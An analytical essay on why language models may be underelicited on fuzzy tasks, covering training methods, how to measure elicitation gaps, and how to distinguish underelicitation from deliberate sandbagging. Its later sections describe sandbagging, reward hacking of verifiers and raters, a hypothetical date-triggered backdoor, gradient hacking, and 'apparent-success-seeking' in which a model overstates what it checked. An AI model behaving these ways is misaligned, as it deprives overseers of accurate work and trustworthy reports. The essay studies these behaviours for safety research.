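# Underelicitation on fuzzy tasks: why language models may do worse than they can where quality is hard to measure

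## How language models are trained, and which tasks can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every word that might come next. Underelicitation is the gap between how well a model does a task and how well it could do it with a modest amount of further prompting or training. Some researchers think the gap is widest on tasks that require judgement, where no test or answer key can score the result. Their reasons begin with how developers train these models.

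Suppose a user asks a model to train a spam filter on two versions of a data set, compare the error rates, and say what the difference implies. A program can check most of the training and comparison by running the code and recomputing the error rates from the same files. But no program can check the interpretation. The difference might be due to cleaner labels in one version, chance, or a quirk of formatting that affected the filter, and two competent statisticians could disagree about the same numbers. A developer can therefore use an automatic score to train the model to code better, but needs human judgment to train it to interpret results better.

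### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. Each stage adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score. The stages differ in where that score comes from and in the resources needed to produce it.

Pretraining comes first. The network works through a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and at each position the training program compares the network's predicted probabilities with the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. For a passage of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the quantity to reduce is

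$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token in view of the ones before it. The text acts as its own answer key, so nobody has to label anything. The money goes on computation and on gathering and filtering the text. But the score measures resemblance to what people have written, good and bad alike. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had absorbed a great deal about illnesses and remedies, and some ways of prompting it suggested that it could put this to use. Asked plainly for health advice, it tended to carry on in the manner of a random internet user.

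Supervised fine-tuning narrows the imitation to good answers. Developers collect requests paired with such answers and train the network on them with the same loss. These demonstrations are expensive because someone who can do the task well has to write them. A demonstration of a careful tax opinion, for example, costs about as much as the opinion itself. Developers increasingly have other models draft the answers, which costs less but makes the quality of the answers depend on the drafting model. Imitation also ties the model's skill to that of whoever wrote the demonstrations.

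In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from worked examples. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model.

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They cannot read the millions of attempts that training needs, so developers fit a second network, a reward model, to predict their choices. The usual form is

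$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score the same, the formula predicts an even split; if A scores one point higher, it predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A. The language model then trains against $r$. A comparison takes less time and skill than a demonstration, since plenty of people can pick the better of two summaries without being able to write either, but each one still takes a person's attention.

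Cotra describes an early success from 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues trained a model in this way to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the posters' own. But when the researchers optimised the model too strongly against the reward model, it produced repetitive and offensive summaries, so they had to add a penalty for straying too far from human demonstrations. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, identified the underlying weakness: the score represents "what looks good to humans", and a model soon learns to game it. Karpathy also asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

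Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids that question by keeping to tasks that have an objective reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook survey, lists the domains where a program can do the grading: mathematics, through symbolic algebra and proof checkers; code, through unit tests; formal logic; factual questions with an entry in a database; and games, through the result. Training seeks to maximise

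$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and "verify" is a program that returns, for example, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a reference copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Stiennon and colleagues added a penalty for the same purpose.

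Once a verifier exists, producing another score takes little more than computer time, but building the verifier can take a lot of work. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes models that operate graphical interfaces such as desktop software, explains that these tasks are laborious to write by hand because the instruction, the starting state of the software and the reward must all agree. *UI-Mate* requires every verifier $R$ to satisfy $R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0$ and $R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$, meaning that it gives no credit before the model has done anything and full credit for a reference version of the finished task. A verifier can meet that condition and still fail to check what the instruction asked for, so *UI-Mate* adds a stage that tests and repairs the verifiers.

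A program that checks answers can also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the main advantage of verifiable rewards is that there is no reward model to fool, and it names only one way they can fail, which is that an answer passes the check without being correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined verifiers for mathematics, code and structured output, and found that realistic bugs caused whole families of wrong answers to be scored as right, and that optimisation then steered models towards those answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend.

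Tasks outside the verifiable domains also get a reward. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), the reward for subjective qualities such as creativity usually comes from human feedback, a learned preference model or a language model's annotations. Developers can also combine this kind of grading with automatic checks in one task. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) breaks each task into a list of criteria. Ordinary code checks criteria such as whether the answer gives the right time or option letter, and a language model judges criteria such as whether the answer conveys the same meaning as the reference in different words. The interpretation of the spam-filter result would therefore get a score too, but a person or a language model would assign it, and any mistakes in their grading would carry over into training.

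### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and kinds of research

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used "fuzzy tasks" to mean tasks for which no simple algorithm generates an adequate training signal. Her examples were giving health advice, summarising, answering questions and writing stories. She contrasted these with the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, and enough training on that signal alone can bring out all the playing strength the system is capable of. Health advice has no such signal, so a developer would naturally turn to human demonstrations or feedback. But if the model could give better advice than people can demonstrate, or even recognise, it is far from obvious how to get it to do so or how to tell when one has succeeded.

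Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supplied the opposite term, "crisp", in a 2024 essay, *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, follow him in treating crisp and fuzzy as ends of a spectrum in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In their account, a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

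Cotra's definition concerns what a developer has available to train on, while the later one concerns whether anyone can state what success is and whether experts agree about it. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI systems, offers a practical test for the later definition, in which two experts each write a checking program from the same task description. If the task is well specified, any answer that passes one program will also pass the other. Two experts could do this for the error rates in the spam-filter request, but they would struggle to write any program that checks the implications. The guide also says to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun", which deliberately excludes fuzzy work from such test sets.

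Bowkis and colleagues also separate fuzzy tasks that people judge well, even though they cannot explain how, from those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They call the second kind hard to supervise. Developers can reduce random errors by averaging more ratings, but this does not remove a bias that raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, and a model trained on those ratings learns to satisfy the bias.

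Their evidence that such tasks are common in research comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because later work could expose it. The paper's argument is that such correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence.

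In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls number-go-up research by whether a clear metric improved, and much of the work on making AI systems more capable is of this kind. They judge normal science by whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. This category includes physics and biology, and also mathematics, because it has strong, well-established methods of checking. In conceptual research, evaluators can't rely on experiments or formal methods, so they have to judge the work by thinking about it. His standard example is philosophy, and he also includes futurism and some political debate. He considers humanity's record of reaching consensus in these fields much weaker.

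The spam-filter request can involve all of these categories. Checking whether the error rate fell is number-go-up. Asking whether cleaner labels explain the fall is normal science, and the researcher can test it by cleaning the other data set and running the filter again. Asking whether a filter ought to block mail that its recipient might have wanted is conceptual. Carlsmith's scheme does not match the division between crisp and fuzzy tasks exactly, since it groups mathematics, which is crisp, with the fuzzier question of whether a finding is interesting. The scheme also draws attention to whether a judgement can be corrected later. An experiment may overturn a fuzzy judgement in normal science, but a bad judgement in conceptual research can stand for a very long time.

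### Six cases

The definitions are easier to assess on particular tasks.

| Task | What can settle it | What remains for judgement | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem | Crisp |
| Code with tests | The tests, as far as they go | Design, side effects, honest reporting | Crisp in part |
| Recognising a bus in a photograph | Almost anyone who looks | Very little | Fuzzy, easy to supervise |
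| Forecast that resolves in a year | The event | The quality of the reasoning, until then | Fuzzy now, crisp later |
| Short story | Nothing outside its readers | Nearly everything | Fuzzy, with the difficulty of supervision in dispute |
| Research proposal | Sometimes the finished research | Whether the question is worth asking | Fuzzy, usually hard to supervise |

Writing a formal proof in a language such as Lean is a fully crisp task, because a computer can check every step. But most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary prose, which a careful referee has to check. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that current models make.

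Tests can check code, but only in part. *sudo L7* (2026) sets coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software, 60 engineering tasks and grades them on 1,287 criteria. Deterministic checks, mostly the projects' own tests, exist for only 44 of the tasks. A quarter of the criteria concern avoiding a plausible mistake, such as breaking a neighbouring feature. Another 90 concern truthful reporting, and the agent must meet 66 of these to pass the relevant tasks. Testing the code does not check the agent's account of what it did. A reader who commented on Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argued that every long, supposedly crisp task is full of fuzzy decisions about what to plot, how to lay out the code and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues accept a similar point about automated safety testing. It therefore seems better to describe parts of a task as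 crisp than the whole task.

Bowkis and colleagues treat recognising a bus in a photograph as a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down the rule that separates buses from vans and lorries. But people hardly ever disagree about buses, so the task would be crisp by the other half of their definition. Cotra would probably not count it as fuzzy, because she excludes cases where an existing data set already demonstrates what people want, and there are many labelled photographs of roads. A developer who has no rule can pay people to label examples and then train on the labels as if they were an answer key, which works as long as the labels are right. This method fails on harder tasks because they lack a dependable judge, and the lack of a written rule matters much less.

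A forecast can be checked only after the outcome is known. Anyone can then compute a score such as the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. A single miss is weak evidence that 70% was the wrong number, so the developer needs many forecasts and may have to wait a year to score them. The developer can avoid the wait by using questions that were resolved after the model's training text ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing the same for research, with completed projects too recent for the model to have read about. This approach helps little with the futurism that Carlsmith has in mind, because questions about distant or unprecedented events have no set of resolved cases to use.

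Readers know at once whether they enjoyed a short story, but they disagree, and no later event shows who was right.

A research proposal is harder to check than the forecast but easier to check than the story. If someone carries out the research, the results give some evidence of the proposal's quality, but a good idea can fail through bad luck, and nobody learns what the rejected proposals would have found. Leike says that he and his colleagues do not know how to reliably evaluate research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. He adds that his field spends only a small fraction of its research time on decisions of taste, so a model without research taste could still do a great deal of useful work.

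### Who checks, with what help, and after how long

The last column of the table depends on who does the checking. Cotra based a research programme called "sandwiching" on this fact. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looks for a way to bring the weaker group's judgements up to the stronger group's. One of her examples is translation between English and French. Someone fluent in both languages spots a mistranslation quickly, while someone with one language and a dictionary may miss it. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "relative hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and value them for experiments because the expert's judgements can serve as the standard for measuring everyone else's.

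Raters can check more tasks when they have help. Cotra suggests using models to explain technical terms or to find and summarise papers for the rater, and splitting a problem among many people. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, controlled quality and asked clearer questions, which gave better results than simply collecting ratings would have. How far assistance can go is an open question. Carlsmith doubts that it would enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to evaluate new research in string theory.

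Checking also takes less effort when the checker already knows the work. Under *benchmarking real work*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, software engineers would save a copy of their codebase and a rough specification before starting a job. When they finish, an AI system would turn the specification into a task for a model to attempt, with conditions that a language model would check the attempt against. Because the engineer has just solved the problem, they can review those conditions, or grade the attempt directly, with far less effort than a stranger would need. The proposal is a response to existing test suites such as HCAST, a collection of tasks for measuring AI agents, which contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overstate what models can do on long projects.

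Some fuzzy work becomes checkable with time, as forecasts do. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a document on company culture. Nobody can score it well just by reading it, but it may affect profit, which a company can measure. Similarly, a new idea for making AI more capable eventually shows up in benchmark results. Griffin also describes a trade-off between how direct the feedback is and how safe it is to collect. Training a model to increase the value of a simulated trading account is safe but reveals less than using a real account, which can lose money. The most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but they could be harmed if it fails, so researchers begin with petri dishes, which are safe but may mislead. For research on controlling a future, far more capable system, the direct test would be to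 build the system and see whether catastrophe follows, which nobody could responsibly do.

When no one can check an output directly, an evaluator can examine the process that produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes these two kinds of evaluation and observes that most real evaluation mixes them. A patient who cannot assess a diagnosis, for example, relies on the doctor's training and record. Similarly, evaluators could study a model's behaviour on tasks where people can check the output, to judge how far to trust it on tasks where they cannot.

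These conditions help explain a disagreement about writing. Bowkis and colleagues call writing an easy-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that people can provide a reliable training signal for it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) treats "conceptual/writing tasks" as central examples of work that is very hard to check. Experts often disagree about such work and programs can't check it. The subject may also be conceptually confusing, and checking the work may be little easier than producing it. That last condition fits a long strategy memo, because the only way to find out whether its argument holds is to think it through, which may take as long as writing it did, but a listener can rate a wedding toast after hearing it once. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different kinds of writing in mind. However, a single document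 can present both problems, because any reader can rate its prose but few can rate its claims.

Neither side has strong evidence on the point. Bowkis and colleagues assert that people give a reliable signal on writing, but cite no study of it. They attribute the models' good performance on such tasks to training on similar ones with human feedback or the model's own critique. Greenblatt draws mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and says his tasks are harder and less typical than most people's. A fairly simple experiment would help. Readers would rate a set of essays quickly, then rate them again after having a day and an expert's critique of each essay. If the order changed much, quick ratings would be a poor training signal, at least for essays of that kind.

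## What underelicitation means and how it could be measured

A formula makes the definition of underelicitation more exact. Let $q$ be the average quality of a model's work on some task, $M$ the model as people now use it, and $M_e$ the same model after an elicitation procedure $e$, such as a new prompt, a set of tools or a fine-tuning run. The elicitation gap for a budget $B$ is

$$G(B) = \max_{e \,:\, \mathrm{cost}(e) \le B} q(M_e) \;-\; q(M)$$

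The budget covers data, computation and people's effort. The maximum runs over every procedure that fits within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. If doing nothing counts as a procedure, the gap is never negative, and it never shrinks as the budget grows.

A claim about the gap means little without a stated budget. If the budget is zero, the model must be left as it is, so the gap is zero on every task. If the budget is unlimited, a developer could collect a million Hungarian legal opinions and train the model on them for months. The model's eventual skill at Hungarian law would then count as a hidden ability today, even though most of it would have come from the training.

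The right elicitation budget depends on the purpose of the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses tests for dangerous abilities, where elicitation should put an upper limit on what a model might do in use. If the concern is that a malicious user will draw out something harmful, the testers need at least as much skill and labour as that user. The essay's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. A company that wants better strategy memos would set a smaller budget, based on what it would pay for the improvement.

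### A worked example

Suppose an insurer wants a model to identify which policy clause each customer letter concerns. Lawyers have already labelled the letters, so the insurer can score the model's answers. It sets aside 400 letters for testing and uses others to write prompts and train the model.

| Procedure | Cost | Accuracy | Gap at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Nothing | 52% | 0 points |
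| Prompt with guidelines that a lawyer wrote in an afternoon | $500 | 64% | 12 points |
| Fine-tuning on 300 labelled letters | $5,000 | 78% | 26 points |
| Fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled letters | $700,000 | 90% | 38 points |

For the same model and the same letters, the gap is 12, 26 or 38 points, depending on how much the insurer is willing to spend. Chance accounts for little of this variation, since with 400 letters the standard error of each accuracy is at most 2.5 points.

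The model gained 26 points from at most the first 300 letters, then needed more than 160 times as many to gain another 12. The fast early rise is weak evidence that pretraining had already given the model most of the skill, and that it only had to learn what kind of answer the insurer wanted. The evidence is weak because models can also learn some new behaviours quickly. For example, Redwood Research suggests that a developer could probably train even GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. That would not show that GPT-2 already had this behaviour before the training.

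Developers can partly separate teaching from eliciting by testing on material unlike the training set. The insurer could train on letters about home insurance and also test on letters about car insurance. If accuracy rises on both, the model probably had a general skill to draw on. If it rises only on home insurance, the model may have lacked the skill, or the training may have been too narrow to bring it out.

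The table also covers only what the insurer tried. Another lawyer with the same free afternoon might have written guidelines that reached 71%. So, apart from sampling error, the true gap at that budget is at least as large as the measured one.

### What "capable" means

The same difficulty came up in a dispute about what it means for a model to be capable of a task. Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, proposed that if a model is capable of a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can nearly always get the model to do it. One commenter objected that this is false, true by definition or too vague to assess, depending on the meaning of "capable". Research papers had tended to call a model capable of a task if a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task. That definition makes the hypothesis circular, because "capable" already means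 that training works.

The commenter offered several test cases in which one could say either that the model was capable all along or that it became capable later. In one, a person spends a fixed amount of time writing prompts, fails, and declares the model incapable, and then a second person succeeds in the same amount of time with a better prompt. In another, a developer who has spent $100 million on pretraining spends $1,000 on fine-tuning and gets a 50% success rate, then spends $1 million with a larger data set and gets 95%. In a variant, the developer reaches 95% for $1,000 by choosing better data. In two other cases, a researcher in 2033 gets GPT-4 to do something that earlier testers could not get it to do, and an expert reads the model's failed attempts and writes guidelines that let it succeed.

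A second commenter proposed a repair that uses two budgets. A model is capable of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on a small, hypothetical set of at most 1,000 demonstrations, written by people who know how to do the task but do not tailor their demonstrations to the model. People can get the model to do the task if they would succeed with a large real budget, such as 1% of the cost of pretraining. The hypothesis can now be false, because it claims that whenever 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough, a well-funded team can succeed without them. The team may have no demonstrations because its members cannot do the task themselves, though people can often check work that they cannot do.

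The revised definition has a separate test for models that pursue goals and might be able to interfere with their own training (gradient hacking). Fine-tuning might reveal little about what such a model can do, so the test is whether it would do the task if the task served its goals.

The test with demonstrations is more useful for measuring underelicitation, because a model can try hard and still use a poor method. In the case of the expert's guidelines, the model may have been trying from the start. This could easily happen on fuzzy tasks. A model whose graders taught it to write smooth, confident memos may be doing its best by the standards it learned, but it would still write better ones after seeing good examples.

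The critic thought that the 2033 result would refute the repaired hypothesis, but that the better prompt and the expert's guidelines would not. The proposer replied that whether the 2033 result would refute it depends on how many resources each attempt took. If both attempts took few resources, the later success might show only that people had learned better methods in the meantime. If both took many, the later training could have taught GPT-4 something new.

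The proposer also pointed out that the large budget is impractical for many abilities at once. A developer can afford to spend 1% of the pretraining cost on each of a few abilities, but doing so for 1,000 abilities would cost ten times as much as pretraining. Most abilities would therefore get only a cheap attempt, which often fails for accidental reasons.

The limit of 1,000 demonstrations is also arbitrary, and reaching it takes much more work for some tasks than for others. If a lawyer can label a letter in five minutes, 1,000 letters take about two weeks. If a good research proposal takes 40 hours to write, 1,000 proposals take one person about 20 years. Setting the limit in money or hours would make comparisons between crisp and fuzzy tasks fairer.

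### When nobody can score the work

The insurer could fill in its table because its letters had right answers. With a strategy memo, a developer has no reliable figure for the quality of the present work or for the quality of the best work within the budget. Human ratings help only if their errors stay the same. Suppose graders report $\hat q = q + b$, where $b$ is the amount by which they overrate the work. The gap that they measure is

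$$\hat G = G + (b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

If the graders overrate every memo by one point, the measured gain is still correct, but it will be wrong if elicitation changes the size of their error. In another invented example, readers give memos from a plain prompt 6 out of 10 and memos from a fine-tuned model 8, while a perfect judge would have given 5 and 5.5. The measured gain is 2 points, but the true gain is only 0.5. The other 1.5 points come from readers overrating the fine-tuned model's memos by more.

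The measured gap is likely to be too large in this way when the developer trains on ratings from the same readers, since training favours whatever those readers reward. It can also be too small, because a prompt that makes the model admit the weak points in its argument may produce a better memo but a lower rating.

A developer can avoid the graders' errors by saving forecasts made with a plain prompt and with a better one, then scoring both sets once the outcomes are known. If the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the developer needs about 100 independent questions for an average improvement of 0.03 to equal two standard errors. The developer needs more questions if many of them depend on the same election.

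A memo is harder to score this way. Its predictions can be checked, but if the company follows its advice, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. For some work, the answer comes too late to be useful. For example, it is often unclear even after two years whether a research agenda in AI safety is any good.

Developers can also use tasks that experts can judge but the people training the model cannot, as in Cotra's sandwiching. To estimate the gap, experts would score the model's work under a plain prompt and again after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, and developers would compare the scores. If the experts also score a version trained only on non-experts' ratings, developers learn how much of the gap trainers without expertise could close. This seems the best method for ordinary professional work, such as legal or medical advice, where competent judges exist and the main obstacle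 is paying them. However, the experts' shared biases remain in the scores, and the method can't be used directly on questions for which nobody is a reliable expert.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different kind of check, using completed research that is too recent for the model to have read about. An evaluator could show the model a project's question and early data, ask it to predict the result of the next experiment, and compare the prediction with the actual result. The comparison is much less useful for judging the model's own proposals, because the records cover only the experiments the researchers ran. If the evaluator scores proposals by their resemblance to the real project, a model that thinks of a better experiment will score lower. Published projects are also more likely to have succeeded, so a model that always predicts success would look better than it is. Adding abandoned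 projects would help, if research groups were willing to share them.

### Estimating the gap from tasks that programs can check

These methods all require new data. In an online discussion about untapped abilities in AI models, one participant proposed a rough estimate that relies on existing results. The participant accepted that models may be underelicited on messy tasks with objectives that are hard to check. But developers have done a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which should have brought out much of what the models can do there. If one cautiously assumes that better elicitation could raise performance on messy tasks to the same level, and no higher, then

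$$G_{\text{messy}} \le q_{\text{checkable}} - q_{\text{messy}}$$

This subtraction needs a common scale, since it makes no sense to subtract a reader's rating of a memo from a pass rate on software tests. The participant acknowledged that working out the exact transfer between the two kinds of task is not trivial. One possible scale is how long a task takes a professional. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on programming tasks that take a professional eight hours and on planning tasks that take two. The argument would then imply that better elicitation could make the model succeed on planning tasks up to four times as long.

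But a planning task and a programming task that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for a model. A programmer gets error messages along the way and can try again, while a planner may get no feedback until the plan fails. Some of the difference in performance would then remain no matter how well the developer elicited the model.

In the same discussion, one participant attributed models' blunders at running a simulated vending business and at open-ended computer tasks largely to poor elicitation. This participant saw far fewer such errors in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which has better supporting software and models with more training on the task. Another replied that models are worse at operating a computer through its graphical interface than at coding, so the extra errors are not much evidence of underelicitation. A defender of the first view agreed that the graphical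 interface is harder, but still expected that much more work on elicitation would remove a large part of the errors. The number of errors cannot show how much underelicitation contributes without a measure of how hard the tasks are.

The estimate is probably too high for most messy tasks. Heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills as well as eliciting existing ones, so much of its coding performance comes from training that a modest budget could not match on other tasks. An overestimate is acceptable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model's dangerous abilities, which was the participant's main concern.

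An estimate that is too low would be worse for that aim, and this could happen if a model had more hidden ability at some messy task than at coding. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that recognises who runs an anonymous Twitter account from its style and content, which a human tester in a hurry would be unlikely to manage. The model's coding scores would not reveal this ability. The estimate also becomes uninformative when a model solves nearly every problem in the checkable tests, because it then can't rule out nearly perfect work on messy tasks.

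Evaluators could test the argument on messy tasks where experts can judge the work or later outcomes can be used to check it. They would try hard to elicit the model's best work and see whether, on a common scale, it ever did better on these tasks than at coding. Even a few clear cases would show that coding performance is not a reliable upper limit on performance on messy tasks.

### Why fine-tuning can miss an ability

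Most of these methods treat a fine-tuned model's score as close to the best the model can do. Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full ability, even if the model doesn't resist.

Demonstrations show how people do a task, which may not be the best way for a model to do it. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants. A model that learned to imitate the participants might check its score less often and do worse. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but there may be too many possibilities to search.

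Human demonstrators and graders may also be less able than the model, and then neither imitation nor ratings will bring out its best work. Redwood Research thinks this might become a problem only when models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week producing or evaluating something that a model does in five minutes. This argument is more reassuring for a long calculation than for a philosophical argument, where an extra week of thought may leave the evaluator just as unsure.

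A developer may also be able to collect only a handful of good demonstrations, which may not be enough. The result of fine-tuning can also depend on how the developer formats the data, as one researcher concluded after fine-tuning failed to bring out GPT-3.5's ability at chess.

Fine-tuning may be unable to bring out some abilities because they did not come from direct training. Redwood Research imagines a model that learns during use by updating an internal state. In training, it learns over periods of days, and the ability happens to extend to a month. Fine-tuning could not bring out the month-long ability if training it directly failed to converge, as often happens when corrections have to pass back through a very long sequence of steps. The example is speculative and depends on the model's architecture.

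Redwood Research also sketches a counterargument, which it offers only as a plausible guess about how training changes a model. If a model does well in one setting and badly in a very similar one, little information separates the two settings, so a few training examples might be enough to carry the good performance across. For example, a model that finds the flaws in a stranger's memo but misses the same flaws in its own might need very little training to find them in both. The argument applies only if the model already performs well somewhere, which may not be the case for the hardest fuzzy tasks.

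Researchers can test an elicitation method by training a model with a known score to do worse, then checking whether the method restores the score. But as Redwood Research points out, this shows recovery only up to a level the researchers have already observed. If the insurer deliberately weakened its model and the method brought it back to 78%, the method would pass, even if the original model could have reached 85% with the same budget. To run the test on strategy memos, the researchers would first need a score for the original model's memos that they had good reason to trust.

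## How underelicitation differs from deliberate sandbagging

Even a trustworthy score would show only that a model can do better work than it usually does, not why its usual work is worse. The model might have misunderstood the request, or it might have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. A developer would respond to these cases differently, but the work can look the same in both.

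### One shallow review, five explanations

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether cleaner labels produce a better spam filter. The researcher plans to train one filter on the original messages and another on a cleaned copy, then test each on messages held out from its own copy. This is a serious flaw because the two error rates would come from different test sets, so a lower rate might only mean that the cleaned messages are easier to classify. Asked to review the plan, a model praises the clear aims, asks for more data and corrects two typos, but does not mention the test sets.

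The simplest explanation is that the model cannot do better. It may not understand why the two filters need a common test set, or it may lose track of details in a long document. This explanation doesn't require the model to want anything or have any idea what the researcher expects. If it is correct, the model will keep missing the flaw after reasonable elicitation, such as showing it a three-sentence version of the plan or fine-tuning it on good reviews of other plans. Continued failure is strong evidence of inability, but not proof.

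Or the model may have the ability, but nothing in its training linked that ability to requests of this kind. It can explain why error rates from different test sets are not comparable, but it does not look for the problem when asked to "review this plan". This explanation also requires no motive to underperform. A researcher can reveal the knowledge by asking whether the two error rates are comparable, but that question can also give the answer away. The researcher should therefore ask it about sound plans too, because a model that was only following the hint would find the same flaw in those.

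*Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a real case of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a fill-in-the-blank exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook by default, but could complete it correctly when prodded. The prodding worked only because the person doing it knew what to ask about, and someone who knew no Greek would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

The model may also misunderstand what the researcher wants. It then represents a standard and tries to meet it, but the standard is wrong, such as the friendly comments a colleague might offer before a deadline. A general instruction to look for anything that would invalidate the conclusion, as a strict referee would, should then be enough for the model to find the flaw without being told where to look. Goedecke, in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, recalls that early coding agents behaved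 as if they were human workers. Asked to review every file in a codebase, they would look at a few, decide that the request was unreasonable and give up. This is a commentator's recollection, not a measurement, but it illustrates how a model that misjudges how much work is reasonable can produce a shallow review.

Alternatively, training may have taught the model to produce whatever makes a review look thorough. The model could learn habits that respond to the features graders reward without having any concept of a grader. Its review might include a heading for threats to validity and a confident statement that the comparison is sound, even though the model never examined the comparison. A stricter instruction might only make the review sound stricter. The main sign would be work that is worse where readers can't easily check it, but just as polished. If experts who skimmed a set of reviews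 preferred the ones that careful readers rated poorly, the model would probably have learned to satisfy readers who skim.

The same habit should appear in unrelated tasks. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found correlated rates of bad behaviour across tasks, which may reflect a general tendency to bluff. But it notes that the correlation could have another common cause, such as the developer's priorities.

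Finally, the model may be sandbagging. This requires it to represent, in some form, that it could write a better review, and to have a goal that a worse review would advance. Its performance should then depend on the consequences of doing well. If it found mismatched test sets in a plan about spam but missed them in an equally difficult plan for restricting AI systems, that would be some evidence of sandbagging, although the model might just have read more about spam filters. Written reasoning that stated the intention to sandbag would be much stronger evidence. Even a model with a motive to sandbag might still do good work, because training would have given it strong habits of doing well.

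More than one explanation can also apply at once. A model might misunderstand the standard and also habitually overstate how much it had checked, so a clearer instruction would fix only part of the review.

### Apparent-success-seeking

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses "apparent-success-seeking" to mean a fairly general learned tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives, together with various more specific bad habits. He compares it to seeking reward, except that the model pursues the appearance of success on the task. He suspects that much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training rather than from a single coherent aim.

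Greenblatt doesn't think this is intentional sabotage. He attributes it to "subconscious" (his quotation marks) drives and rules of thumb, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation (giving a plausible but false account without intending to deceive). In the spam-filter review, the model would write the kind of reassuring sentence that had earned high scores before, without deciding to hide the flaw, and would have little tendency to run a check that might contradict the sentence. Greenblatt presents the category as speculative and says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much is a problem of alignment and how much is a lack of ability.

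Separately, he says that models seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, above all conceptual work and writing. He expects this to have partly different causes from apparent-success-seeking, though he considers the two related. If asked for a review, a model that seeks apparent success might put a lot of work into a long, well-organised one that discourages further questions. A model that barely tries would write something bland and generic, with little effort spent even on its appearance. An instruction or a few examples might be enough to get more work from the second model, but they might make the first model's review longer and more persuasive without making it more accurate.

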